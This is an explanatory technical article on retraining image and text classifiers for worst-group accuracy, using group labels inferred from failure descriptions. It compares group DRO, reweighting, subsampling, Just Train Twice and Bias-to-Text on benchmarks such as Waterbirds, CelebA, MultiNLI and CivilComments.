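# Retraining for worst-group accuracy with group labels inferred from language descriptions

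## Groups, worst-group accuracy and the steps from a description to a retrained model

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Developers usually train one by minimising its average loss over labelled examples, which is called ordinary training or empirical risk minimisation (ERM). If an easily detected property of the input predicts the class for most of those examples, a model can reach a low average loss by using that property alone, but it then fails wherever the property misleads. To repair such a model, a person or another model can describe in words what the failing examples have in common. A second model then marks the training examples that fit the description, and developers retrain the classifier with more weight on the rare cases.

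The standard example is a classifier that has to tell waterbirds from landbirds and relies on the background instead of the bird. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset to study this failure in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted each one onto a background of water (ocean or a natural lake) or land (a bamboo forest or a broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. The background is therefore a spurious attribute, meaning a property of the input that predicts the class in the training data but does not define it.

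A group is all the examples that share a class and a value of the spurious attribute. Two classes and two backgrounds make four groups, and the 4,795 training images are split very unevenly among them. The group sizes below come from *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021). The table in that paper has the class and background names swapped, so the group names here follow Sagawa and colleagues' description of how they built the dataset.

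| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1,057 | 56 |
| Landbirds | 184 | 3,498 |

The 56 waterbirds on land and the 184 landbirds on water are minority groups, meaning groups that break the usual link between class and spurious attribute and are rare in training. A model that answered from the background alone would get 4,555 of the 4,795 images right, an average accuracy of 95%, while getting every image in both minority groups wrong. Worst-group accuracy exposes the problem, because it is the lowest accuracy that a model reaches on any group:

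$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_{g} \frac{\text{correct predictions in group } g}{\text{examples in group } g}$$

For the model that looks only at the background, this is zero.

Measuring worst-group accuracy requires enough images from the rare groups, so Sagawa and colleagues split each class evenly between the two backgrounds in the validation and test sets. When they report average accuracy, they weight each group by its share of the training set, so the average still reflects that set's skew.

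### Three more benchmarks

CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities' faces. The class is hair colour, blond or not, and the spurious attribute is gender. In the training set, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men are. Blond men are the smallest group, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. They are also the only minority group, since 71,629 images show women without blond hair.

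Each MultiNLI example pairs a premise with a hypothesis, and the class is whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither. The spurious attribute is negation, which Sagawa and colleagues count as present if the hypothesis contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". About 76% of such hypotheses are contradictions, an artefact of how crowdworkers wrote them. The smallest of the six groups, entailments with negation, has 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs.

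CivilComments contains comments on online articles, classed as toxic or non-toxic. The spurious attribute is the mention of a demographic identity. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of benchmark datasets, uses 269,038 of the comments for training and tracks eight identities. This gives 16 groups, which overlap because one comment can mention several identities. The smallest group in the test set is 520 toxic comments that mention "other religions", and the training set has similar proportions. A coarse version has four groups and records only whether a comment mentions any of the eight identities. Its smallest training group is 12,731 toxic comments that mention none. Worst-group accuracy over the four groups is a different quantity from worst-group accuracy over the 16, even on the same comments.

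### CLIP

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, introduced CLIP, a model that measures how well a text fits an image. They trained it on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which map their inputs to vectors in the same space. For each training batch of N true pairs, Radford and colleagues adjusted both encoders to raise the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) of the true pairs and lower that of the N² − N mismatched ones. CLIP can then label images without further training. The user writes one text for each candidate label, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and CLIP assigns the image to the text with the highest similarity; a softmax function turns the similarities into probabilities. The wording of these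 texts matters, since "crane" on its own could mean the bird or the machine. Radford and colleagues also found CLIP weak at classifying satellite images, detecting tumours in lymph nodes and counting objects, so it is less promising for labelling spurious attributes in those settings.

### From the first classifier to the second

Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, carried out the whole sequence with one system, Bias-to-Text (B2T). The first step is ordinary training on images and their class labels, which requires no group labels. On Waterbirds, this produces a classifier that relies on the background.

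The developer then runs this classifier on labelled images from outside the training set and, for each class, separates the wrong predictions from the right ones. The images must be new because, as Sagawa and colleagues found, standard networks fit almost every training example, including those from minority groups, which leaves hardly any training errors to inspect. This step produces a set of failures, such as waterbirds classified as landbirds.

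Errors are easier to collect on Waterbirds than they normally would be, because half of the waterbirds in its 1,199-image validation set are on land. A set of the same size with the training set's proportions would contain about 14 waterbirds on land, roughly a tenth as many. A developer who sets aside part of an ordinary skewed dataset may have only a handful of failures in which to spot a pattern.

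The next step turns the set of failures into a description, which is a word, phrase or sentence that names what the failing examples have in common. A person can write it after looking through the images. In B2T, a captioning model writes a sentence about each misclassified image, and a keyword extractor picks out the terms that characterise the captions. For misclassified waterbirds the keywords include "forest", "woods" and "bamboo", and for misclassified landbirds they include "beach", "water" and "lake". Some frequent words, such as "bird" and "species", fit the correctly classified images just as well as the failures, so Kim and colleagues use CLIP to find and discard them. The useful keywords name the unusual setting for each class, land for waterbirds and water for landbirds, so the two lists together cover both values of the spurious attribute.

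In the tagging step, a model called the tagger decides whether a description applies to each training example. Kim and colleagues word the description as candidate texts, such as "a photo of a bird in a forest", and use CLIP to assign each image to the nearest text. For written comments or sentence pairs, a language model can be the tagger. The tagger outputs one attribute value per example. Combining that value with the class label, which the developer already has, gives an inferred group label, which many papers call a "pseudo group label". A true group label comes from human annotation or from the way the dataset was built. Since the class label is fixed, a tagging mistake can move a waterbird from the water group to the land group but cannot change its class to landbird.

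Retraining uses the training examples, their class labels and the inferred group labels to produce a second classifier. The developer can weight each example's loss so that small groups count more (reweighting), repeat the examples of small groups (upsampling), or minimise the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss (group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO). Retraining may change the whole network or, in last-layer retraining, only the final linear classifier.

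The last step is to measure the second classifier's accuracy on each group in a test set with true group labels. The lowest of these accuracies is the worst-group accuracy. Inferred labels would make the measurement unreliable, because the mistakes that distorted the training groups could distort the test groups in the same way. A method that trains without true group labels can therefore still need them for a trustworthy score. Benchmarks include these labels, but a developer with a new dataset has to pay for at least a labelled sample. Even with true labels, the score is noisy when the worst group is small. On 520 comments, an accuracy near 70% has a standard error of about two percentage points from the choice of test comments alone.

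### Three kinds of error in the inferred labels

A wrong-attribute error occurs when the description names something other than the spurious attribute, or misses one of several. B2T made a minor error of this kind on Waterbirds. Its highest-scoring keyword for misclassified landbirds was "seagull", although gulls belong to the waterbird class. The water in the background had apparently misled the captioner, as it had the classifier. The list also included "beach" and "lake", so a reader could still tell that the background was the problem.

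An attribute that is only correlated with the right one is harder to catch. In one experiment on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the attribute *Male* with *Wearing Lipstick*. Groups based on lipstick are partly correct, but they put women without lipstick among the men. The risk of missing an attribute altogether is greater when there are many. On CivilComments, for example, the description "mentions Muslims" covers one of eight identities. Kim and colleagues warn that captioners trained on web data may write uninformative captions for medical and satellite images, which would leave the developer with no usable attribute.

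In a level-of-detail error, the description names the right attribute too narrowly or too broadly. The clearest example is "bamboo" for "land", since the land backgrounds in Waterbirds are partly bamboo forest and partly broadleaf forest. The harm depends on the question put to the tagger. An accurate tagger would leave the broadleaf forests out of the land group if asked whether each image shows bamboo, but would probably still put most of them in it if asked to choose between "bamboo" and "ocean". Kim and colleagues present the finer keywords as an advantage over the label "land", and the keywords do help someone trying to understand the failure. For tagging, the researchers use several keywords together as group names, which makes the result less dependent on any one of them.

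MultiNLI has the opposite problem. The description "the hypothesis contains a negation" is sensible, but it is broader than the benchmark's list of four words, which doesn't include "not". A language model that applies it correctly would mark "The man is not asleep" as negated, while the sentence's true group label is "no negation". The description is arguably better than the benchmark here, but the disagreement still counts as an error when anyone compares the two sets of labels.

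A tagger can still apply an exactly correct description to the wrong examples. Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, show Waterbirds images whose backgrounds contain both land and water. The true background label of such an image depends on which category of photograph Sagawa and colleagues took the background from, so a tagger that has only the image can reasonably choose the other label.

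Tagging errors affect rare groups most, because even a low error rate on a large group can add many wrong images to a small one. Suppose a tagger finds all 56 waterbirds on land and correctly tags 95% of the 1,057 waterbirds on water. The other 5% add 53 images to the inferred group of waterbirds on land, and its purity, the share of its images that belong there, drops to about 51%. Nearly half of the images that retraining is meant to emphasise would then show waterbirds on water, the combination from which the first classifier learned its shortcut.

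On a benchmark, researchers can separate the sources of error by giving the tagger the true attribute names, "land" and "water", instead of the generated description. Any remaining disagreement with the true group labels comes from tagging or from ambiguity in the labels themselves. A developer with a new dataset has no true names or labels to compare against. They may notice that the description names an implausible or oddly narrow attribute, but they can find tagging errors only by checking a sample of the tagged examples by hand. If the minority group is as rare as waterbirds on land, about 1.2% of the data, a random sample of 500 would contain around six of its members, so the sample has to come mainly from the examples that the tagger placed in the small groups. The developer can use this sample to estimate the purity of the small groups, but not how many of their true members the tagger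 placed in the large ones.

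## Retraining with true group labels and with none

Inferred group labels are useful only if retraining with them gives higher worst-group accuracy than retraining with no group labels. Measuring how much their errors reduce accuracy also requires the worst-group accuracy that the classifier would reach with true labels. Researchers have measured worst-group accuracy with true labels and with none on the four benchmarks, and both figures vary considerably with how they train and tune the classifier.

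### Fixed weights and balanced samples

Suppose a training set has $n$ examples in $m$ groups, with $n_g$ examples in group $g$. In ordinary training, a group's influence is proportional to its size. Inverse-frequency reweighting cancels that effect with these weights:

$$w_g = \frac{n}{m\,n_g}, \qquad \min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_{g_i}\,\ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $\ell$ for the loss on one example and $g_i$ for the group of example $i$. Every group now has the same total weight. On Waterbirds, a waterbird on land gets a weight of 21.4 and a landbird on land gets 0.34, so an error on the waterbird counts about 62 times as much.

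Upsampling reaches the same balance by drawing each example with probability $1/(m\,n_g)$, which makes all groups equally likely. In 4,795 draws from Waterbirds, each of the 56 waterbirds on land appears about 21 times on average. Sagawa et al. and Idrissi et al. both implement reweighting with this kind of sampling, so the "reweighting" results below come from balanced draws.

In subsampling, the developer keeps as many examples from each group as the smallest group contains and discards the rest:

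$$n_g^{\text{kept}} = \min_{h} n_h \quad \text{for every group } g$$

This leaves 224 of the 4,795 images on Waterbirds, 5,548 of 162,770 on CelebA and 9,126 of 206,175 sentence pairs on MultiNLI.

### Group DRO

Weights based on size treat the smallest group as the one that needs most help, which is often true but not always. Group DRO goes by the losses themselves:

$$\min_\theta \max_{g} \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i:\,g_i=g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

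An earlier algorithm picked out the worst group at each step and trained on it, but Sagawa and colleagues found this unstable in some settings. They instead keep a weight $q_g$ for each group, with all the weights summing to one, and alternate between updating the weights and updating the model:

1. Draw a group $g$ at random, and then an example $(x, y)$ from it.
2. Replace $q_g$ with $q_g \exp(\eta_q\,\ell(\theta; x, y))$, and divide all the weights by their sum.
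3. Replace $\theta$ with $\theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta; x, y)$.

The constants $\eta_q$ and $\eta_\theta$ set the size of the two steps. Suppose all four Waterbirds groups start with a weight of 0.25, the loss stays at 2 for waterbirds on land and at 0.1 for the other groups, and $\eta_q$ is 0.1. Once each group has come up ten times, the weight on waterbirds on land is 0.69. In real training, the extra weight would lower that group's loss, and the weights would shift towards another group if its loss became the highest. A run takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

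Finding the final weights once and then using plain reweighting may not work for neural networks. Sagawa and colleagues prove that suitable fixed weights exist if the loss is a convex function of the parameters, but neural networks don't meet that condition. Their counterexample for nonconvex losses has two training examples and a single parameter. One value of the parameter keeps the larger of the two losses at 0.6, but every weighted average of the losses has its minimum at a value where the larger loss is 1.0.

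### Networks that fit every training example

Once a large network fits every training example, its loss is almost zero in every group. Multiplying a loss by 21 then changes almost nothing, and the largest group loss is also close to zero. The same parameters therefore minimise the ordinary, reweighted and group DRO objectives, even if the network has memorised the 56 waterbirds on land and learned little that helps it classify new ones.

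Idrissi and colleagues point to a simpler case with an exact result. If a linear boundary can separate the classes, logistic regression without regularisation converges to the boundary farthest from the nearest examples. Only those examples determine the boundary's position, and giving them larger or smaller positive weights doesn't move it. Subsampling can move the boundary because it may delete some of those examples.

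The remedy is to stop the network from fitting every training example. In 2019, Sagawa and colleagues did this either by adding a strong $\ell_2$ penalty, $\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$, which keeps the parameters small, or by ending training after a few passes through the data. They raised $\lambda$ from its usual 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in percent, with ordinary training before the slash and group DRO after it.

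| | Default settings | Strong penalty | Early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0 / 76.9 | 21.3 / 84.6 | 6.7 / 86.0 |
| CelebA | 41.1 / 41.1 | 37.8 / 86.7 | 25.0 / 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.7 / 66.4 | – | 66.0 / 77.7 |

Under default settings, group DRO barely helped on CelebA and MultiNLI. It helped somewhat more on Waterbirds, so how training reaches zero loss probably matters too. Regularisation alone made ordinary training worse on the image datasets, because a network that can't fit every example fails first on the rare ones. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst training group was only 35.7% for ordinary training, compared with 97.5% for group DRO. The penalty also narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy, so most of that advantage carried over to new images. On MultiNLI the penalty didn't help, but early stopping did.

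Even then, small groups overfit more than large ones. Accuracy on waterbirds on land fell by 15.4 points from training to test, while accuracy on landbirds on land fell by 1.0. A low training loss on a small group is therefore weaker evidence of success, and Sagawa and colleagues correct for this by adding a term that depends on group size:

$$\min_\theta \max_{g}\left\{\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i:\,g_i=g}\ell(\theta; x_i, y_i) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\right\}$$

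The square root follows the usual form of theoretical bounds on overfitting, and the developer chooses $C$ on validation data. On Waterbirds the best value was 2, which adds 0.27 to the loss of waterbirds on land and 0.03 to that of landbirds on land. The smaller group therefore counts as the worse one until its training loss is about 0.23 lower than the other's. With the strong penalty, this adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA it raised worst-group accuracy by 1.1 points. A larger value, $C = 4$, favoured the small groups so heavily that the large ones did worse.

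### Simple balancing against group DRO

With regularisation in place, Sagawa and colleagues found group DRO ahead of reweighting on all three of their datasets: by 91.4% to 88.0% on Waterbirds, 88.9% to 83.3% on CelebA and 77.7% to 64.8% on MultiNLI. Idrissi and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2021 with the same tuning budget for every method. They tried 50 random settings per method and dataset, ran each five times, and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. Their worst-group test accuracies, in percent, were:

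| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.5 | 79.7 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Reweighting by class only | 86.1 | 82.9 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 |
| Reweighting by group | 87.6 | 84.3 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Subsampling by group | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | 87.1 | 86.9 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

Group DRO leads overall because of MultiNLI, the only dataset on which the three methods with group labels differed significantly. On the other three datasets, subsampling averages 82.2% and group DRO 81.3%. Idrissi and colleagues suspect that balancing is too drastic for MultiNLI, because only 7% of its hypotheses contain one of the listed negation words. Subsampling discards 96% of the data to remove a fairly mild shortcut, whereas group DRO can raise a group's weight only as far as that group's loss requires.

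Subsampling was also the fastest method, taking 5 minutes per pass through the data compared with 39 for group DRO. It depended least on regularisation. Without early stopping or a strong penalty, it lost 1.5 points on average, while reweighting by group lost 12 and group DRO lost 10.3. This difference fits the argument about linear boundaries.

With ordinary training, which uses no training group labels, Idrissi and colleagues got a worst-group accuracy of 85.5% on Waterbirds and 79.7% on CelebA, compared with 63.7% and 47.8% for Sagawa and colleagues. Idrissi and colleagues searched more widely over learning rates and batch sizes, which probably explains much of the difference. Their stronger baseline reduces the benefit of true labels on Waterbirds from about 28 points to 4, so a large reported gain from inferred labels may partly reflect a poorly tuned baseline.

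More recent papers report nearly the same figures for group DRO as earlier ones, partly because some don't rerun it. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026), for example, takes its Waterbirds and CelebA values from the 2019 paper. *SAGE* (2026) lists 89.9% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) lists 90.6% on Waterbirds, 89.3% on CelebA and 69.0% on CivilComments.

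These values are a reference point, not an upper limit. *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 93.1% on Waterbirds, 89.3% on CelebA and 78.7% on CivilComments without group labels for the training set, but it uses true group labels for the validation set to fit the final classifier and choose the model. It also cautions that its comparison with other methods uses published numbers from experiments that followed different protocols.

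### When true labels fail to help, or do harm

Group DRO protects only the groups that its labels define. In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) prove that any population with several groups has at least one group whose omission from the labels has one of two consequences. Either ordinary training is already optimal for the remaining groups, so group DRO can't improve on it, or group DRO has a solution with a higher loss on the omitted group than ordinary training. Retraining with a description that misses a spurious attribute can therefore increase the loss on some examples, though the proof doesn't imply that every omission is harmful.

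Even with true labels, the makeup of a group can also change between training and testing. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that changing the mix of species within the minority group of Waterbirds notably lowered worst-group accuracy for most methods.

Reweighting can harm a group even when the labels are complete and correct. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, simulated datasets of 10,000 people, each belonging to group A or group B and each with or without some outcome, such as an illness. The outcome occurred in 10% of group B and in about 7%, 10% or 13.5% of group A, which made up either a fifth or half of the population. For each of these six combinations, they generated 3,000 datasets and trained classifiers on 70% of each, with and without weights. They used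 a formula that compares how common each combination of group $s$ and outcome $c$ would be if the two were independent with how common it actually is:

$$w(s,c) = \frac{P(s)\,P(c)}{P(s,c)}$$

These weights remove the link between group and class but, unlike inverse-frequency weights, preserve the overall size of each group and each class. On Waterbirds, they would give a waterbird on land a weight of 14.7, compared with 21.4 under inverse-frequency weighting.

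The harm was greatest when group A was the minority and had the higher rate of illness. With logistic regression, the classifier went from missing 30.7% of the group's ill members to missing 36.8%, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members of the group. It had originally missed a smaller share of cases in group A than in group B, and the gap narrowed from 10.3 points to 2.1. By that measure the weights made the classifier fairer, but about three-quarters of the narrowing came from worse results for group A. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points, so it did not reveal the shift. Group A's results worsened by 3.9 to 6.2 points across all six types of classifier that Ionescu and colleagues tried.

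Small groups lose more because the weights move each group's predicted risk towards the rate in the whole population, which is closest to the majority's rate. When the group with the higher rate was the majority, its share of missed cases rose by only 2.0 points. The same shift can help a minority. When group A had the lower rate, its share of missed cases fell by 11.2 points.

In the simulations, group membership affected the risk of illness in both the training and test data, so the weights removed useful information. In the evenly split Waterbirds test set, by contrast, the background does not predict the type of bird. Before retraining on a described attribute, a developer therefore has to judge whether that attribute will still predict the class where the classifier will be used. Ionescu and colleagues tested only simulated tables with accurate outcome labels, so the size of the harm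 in image or text classifiers remains unknown.

### Just Train Twice

A developer without group labels can still look for the rare examples among a model's mistakes. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, train a first model in the ordinary way but stop early, before it has memorised the exceptions to the shortcut. They collect the training examples that it gets wrong into an error set $E$, and then train a second model that gives those examples more weight:

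$$\min_\theta\; \lambda_{\text{up}} \sum_{i \in E} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i) + \sum_{i \notin E} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

In practice they repeat each example in the error set $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ times. On Waterbirds, training the first model for 40 to 60 passes through the data worked well, and much shorter or longer training lowered worst-group accuracy.

The table shows their worst-group test accuracies. Its last two columns show how much of the training set and of the error set belongs to the "worst group", which there means the group on which ordinary training did worst. All figures are percentages.

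| | Ordinary training | Just Train Twice | Group DRO | Worst group's share of training set | Worst group's share of error set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6 | 86.7 | 91.4 | 1.2 | 19.1 |
| CelebA | 47.2 | 81.1 | 88.9 | 0.9 | 9.4 |
| MultiNLI | 67.9 | 72.6 | 77.7 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| CivilComments | 57.4 | 69.3 | 69.9 | 0.9 | 7.8 |

Just Train Twice closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ordinary training and group DRO on average, but only about half of it on MultiNLI. The worst group in MultiNLI was only 2.2 times as common in the error set as in the training set, so the extra weight went mostly to other examples. The method closed 95% of the gap on CivilComments, but this slightly overstates its performance. Group DRO can't handle overlapping groups, so Liu and colleagues trained it on the coarse version with four groups and tested it on all 16.

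The error set for Waterbirds contains many majority-group images as well as minority-group ones. It includes 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, which are about 16 times as common there as in the training set, and landbirds on water are 7 times as common. But waterbirds on water, a majority group, are also 2.4 times as common, which works out to about half of the error set. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of waterbirds in general. Removing these images from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Part of what Just Train Twice does is therefore to balance the classes, which needs no information about groups.

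In a second test, they replaced each image in the error set with a random one from the same group. Worst-group accuracy hardly changed, at 86.0%. The benefit seems to come from how many examples of each group the error set contains, and very little from which examples the first model got wrong. This is encouraging for inferred labels, since a tagger supplies that kind of information. Unlike an error set, which is a list of examples with no explanation, a tagger also works from a description that people can read and question.

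Later comparisons have been less favourable to Just Train Twice. When Idrissi and colleagues ran it with their own tuning, its worst-group accuracy averaged 74.1% over the four benchmarks, compared with 73.5% for ordinary training and 76.2% for reweighting by class. It also relies on a validation set with true group labels for tuning. When Liu and colleagues tuned it for average accuracy instead, its worst-group accuracy was only 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA. Gourabathina and colleagues found that, without group labels for tuning, it could do substantially worse than ordinary training on GRACE, a registry of heart patients.

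Stronger methods now exist for developers without group labels. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, the best method with no group labels in training or validation was group DRO combined with XRM, which infers the groups without human annotation. It reached 88.1% on Waterbirds, 89.1% on CelebA and 72.2% on CivilComments. The CelebA and CivilComments results match or exceed those for group DRO with true labels, 88.9% and 70.0%. A captioner and a tagger have little room to improve on this, at least in accuracy.

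Most of these figures come from different experiments, but a small study by Kumar (2026), *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, measures both reference points in one set-up. Kumar trains a classifier on Waterbirds, blurs each training image and flags those whose prediction changes, on the theory that predictions on memorised examples change more easily. He then retrains, sampling equally from the four inferred groups defined by class and flag. Worst-group accuracy was 57.3% with ordinary training, 80.8% with the inferred groups and 85.8% with true groups.

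Retraining with the inferred groups achieved about four-fifths of the gain from true labels, although only 169 of the 462 flagged images belonged to a minority group. Kumar concludes that flagging too many images does less harm than missing minority-group images. That is plausible, but he ran the experiment once, on one dataset, and didn't vary the number of wrongly flagged images. His ordinary classifier was also weak by the standards of Idrissi and colleagues, which left more room for any group labels to help.

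## Describing failures automatically with captioners and language models

Like Just Train Twice, Bias-to-Text (B2T) starts from a classifier's errors, but it infers group labels from keywords that describe those errors. Kim and colleagues report that group DRO did slightly better with B2T's groups than with the true ones. If that result holds, developers could train without human group labels.

### From misclassified waterbirds to "bamboo forest"

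Kim and colleagues took a network that Sagawa and colleagues had trained in the ordinary way and ran it on the Waterbirds validation set, which has 266 images of waterbirds according to *SAGE*. In the run for which Kim and colleagues print complete keyword lists, the network classified 75.6% of the waterbirds correctly, leaving about 65 failures to describe.

ClipCap, a captioning model, writes a sentence about each failure. YAKE, an algorithm that ranks the terms in a text by features such as frequency and position, then extracts up to 20 keywords of one to three words each from the captions. On a single graphics card, ClipCap captioned all 19,867 CelebA validation images in about 30 minutes, and extracting and scoring the keywords took another 38 seconds.

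To discard words that fit any bird photograph, B2T compares each keyword $a$ with the images that the network got wrong and with those it got right:

$$s(a) = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{wrong}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{wrong}}} \cos(a, x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{correct}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{correct}}} \cos(a, x)$$

Both sets contain images of a single class, and $\cos(a, x)$ is the CLIP similarity between keyword and image. Two cosines can differ by at most 2, so the published scores must have been multiplied by some factor, probably 100. The table shows some of these scores, along with those Kim and colleagues obtained from three other models that compare images with text.

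| Class | Keyword | CLIP | BLIP | BLIP-2 | OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | bamboo forest | 3.61 | 5.22 | 9.85 | 4.68 |
| Waterbird | woods | 2.24 | 3.47 | 7.08 | 4.43 |
| Waterbird | bird | −0.09 | −0.03 | −0.70 | 0.67 |
| Waterbird | pond | −0.27 | −0.92 | −1.69 | −0.63 |
| Blond | man | 1.06 | 1.19 | 4.04 | 2.23 |
| Blond | player | 0.35 | 0.74 | 2.67 | 1.30 |
| Blond | actress | −1.63 | −1.68 | −4.25 | −2.48 |

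"Bird" fits the failures no better than the successes, so its score is close to zero. "Pond" scores slightly below zero, presumably because the network classifies most waterbirds on ponds correctly. Kim and colleagues keep the keywords that score above 1.0, which for waterbirds also include "bamboo" (2.85) and "forest" (2.27).

On CelebA, "man" scores only 0.06 above the threshold. The four models rank the keywords in much the same order, but their scales differ, and with OpenCLIP or BLIP-2 "player" would also pass. A developer who changes the scoring model therefore needs a new threshold, which is hard to choose without some idea of the right keywords.

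To check that a high score marks a real weakness, Kim and colleagues ranked the waterbirds by their similarity to each keyword and measured how well the ranking separates correct predictions from errors. They used the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 if similarity is unrelated to correctness and lower if the network tends to fail on the most similar images. The area was 0.29 for "bamboo", and across keywords it had a correlation of −0.95 with the score. This correlation is weaker support than it looks, because both quantities describe how CLIP's similarities differ between the same correctly and incorrectly classified images. They would therefore agree even for a keyword that named an incidental feature of the failures.

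The agreement between captioners is more convincing. All five captioners that Kim and colleagues tried produced "man", "forest", "bamboo" and "beach", while only ClipCap produced "rainforest" and "lake". The exact words vary from run to run. The complete list for waterbirds has "tree" and "branch" above the threshold and lacks "bamboo", although either list would lead a reader to the background.

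On chest X-rays, ClipCap wrote captions such as "broken nose", so a developer there needs a different source of text, such as radiologists' reports.

A good keyword doesn't always call for retraining. In ImageNet, a dataset of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, B2T returned "bee" for the class "fly" because some images labelled as flies were bees. Giving that group extra weight during retraining would have reinforced the labelling mistakes.

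### Tagging and retraining with the keywords

CLIP then tags each image with the nearest candidate text, but people still have to make several decisions. Someone has to write templates such as "fowl on a …" and recognise that the keywords for the two classes describe opposite values of one attribute. For CelebA, the candidate texts contrast "man" and "male" with an empty description, although "male" does not appear in the published keyword lists. Kim and colleagues present B2T as an aid to human judgement rather than a replacement for it, and they use it that way themselves.

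The B2T paper tests its tags on three minority groups: blond men, waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. It also ranks the same images with three earlier methods. One uses the first model's confidence, an approach similar to Just Train Twice. Domino clusters images, and Failure Direction fits a linear boundary between right and wrong predictions in CLIP's space. Each method's ROC curve plots the share of the minority group it finds against the share of other images it wrongly includes as the cut-off loosens. B2T's curves are nearly ideal for all three groups and far better than those of the other methods.

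The comparison favours B2T because its candidate texts name the attribute, while the other methods have to find the minority group from the first model's behaviour. ROC curves also don't account for how rare a group is. Half of the waterbirds in the test set are on land, compared with 5% in the training set, so a method with a nearly ideal curve on test images can still infer a training group that contains many images that don't belong in it.

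For the retraining, Kim and colleagues ran group DRO on a network pretrained on ImageNet. They tried eight combinations of learning rate, penalty strength and group-size adjustment, and kept the combination and epoch with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data. They say they followed the protocol of Sagawa and colleagues, which uses true group labels for validation, so they probably still relied partly on human labels to choose the model.

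The strongest competitor in their comparison is *Correct-N-Contrast* (2022), a method that needs no training group labels. It trains a network to give similar features to images of the same class that a first model classified differently. Worst-group test accuracies, in percent, were:

| | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.6 ± 0.3 | 47.7 ± 2.1 |
| Just Train Twice | 83.8 ± 1.2 | 81.5 ± 1.7 |
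| Correct-N-Contrast | 88.5 ± 0.3 | 88.8 ± 0.9 |
| Group DRO, B2T's groups | 90.7 ± 0.3 | 90.4 ± 0.9 |
| Group DRO, true groups | 89.9 ± 1.3 | 90.0 ± 1.5 |

### Do the inferred labels really beat the true ones?

B2T's groups came out ahead of the true labels, but the lead is probably due to chance. It is 0.8 points on Waterbirds and 0.4 on CelebA, and in both cases the spread of the true-label result is larger. If the spreads are standard deviations over three runs, the Waterbirds lead is about one standard error and the CelebA lead is less than half of one. Kim and colleagues suggest instead that noise in the human annotations may explain the lead.

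The test sets are also too small to settle differences of this size. *SAGE* counts 642 waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds test set, and its CelebA figures imply only 180 blond men. If these are the worst groups, the leads amount to about five more correctly classified images in Waterbirds and less than one in CelebA. At 90% accuracy, the choice of test images alone gives a standard error of 1.2 points for the waterbirds and 2.2 for the blond men. Part of that error cancels because both classifiers are tested on the same images, but probably not enough to make a lead of less than one image meaningful.

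Kim and colleagues state that they copied the baseline values from *Correct-N-Contrast*. The rows for ordinary training, Just Train Twice and Correct-N-Contrast match that paper, but the row for group DRO, which uses true group labels, does not. *Correct-N-Contrast* gives group DRO 89.9 ± 0.6 on Waterbirds and 88.9 ± 1.3 on CelebA, so it is unclear where Kim and colleagues got their figure of 90.0 on CelebA.

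Using other published baseline values would change the result. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) lists 91.4 ± 1.1 on Waterbirds and 88.9 ± 2.3 on CelebA for group DRO with true group labels. B2T's groups give a result 0.7 points lower on Waterbirds and 1.5 points higher on CelebA. Baselines copied from other papers also depend on how those papers tuned them, and tuning made a large difference in the experiments of Idrissi and colleagues.

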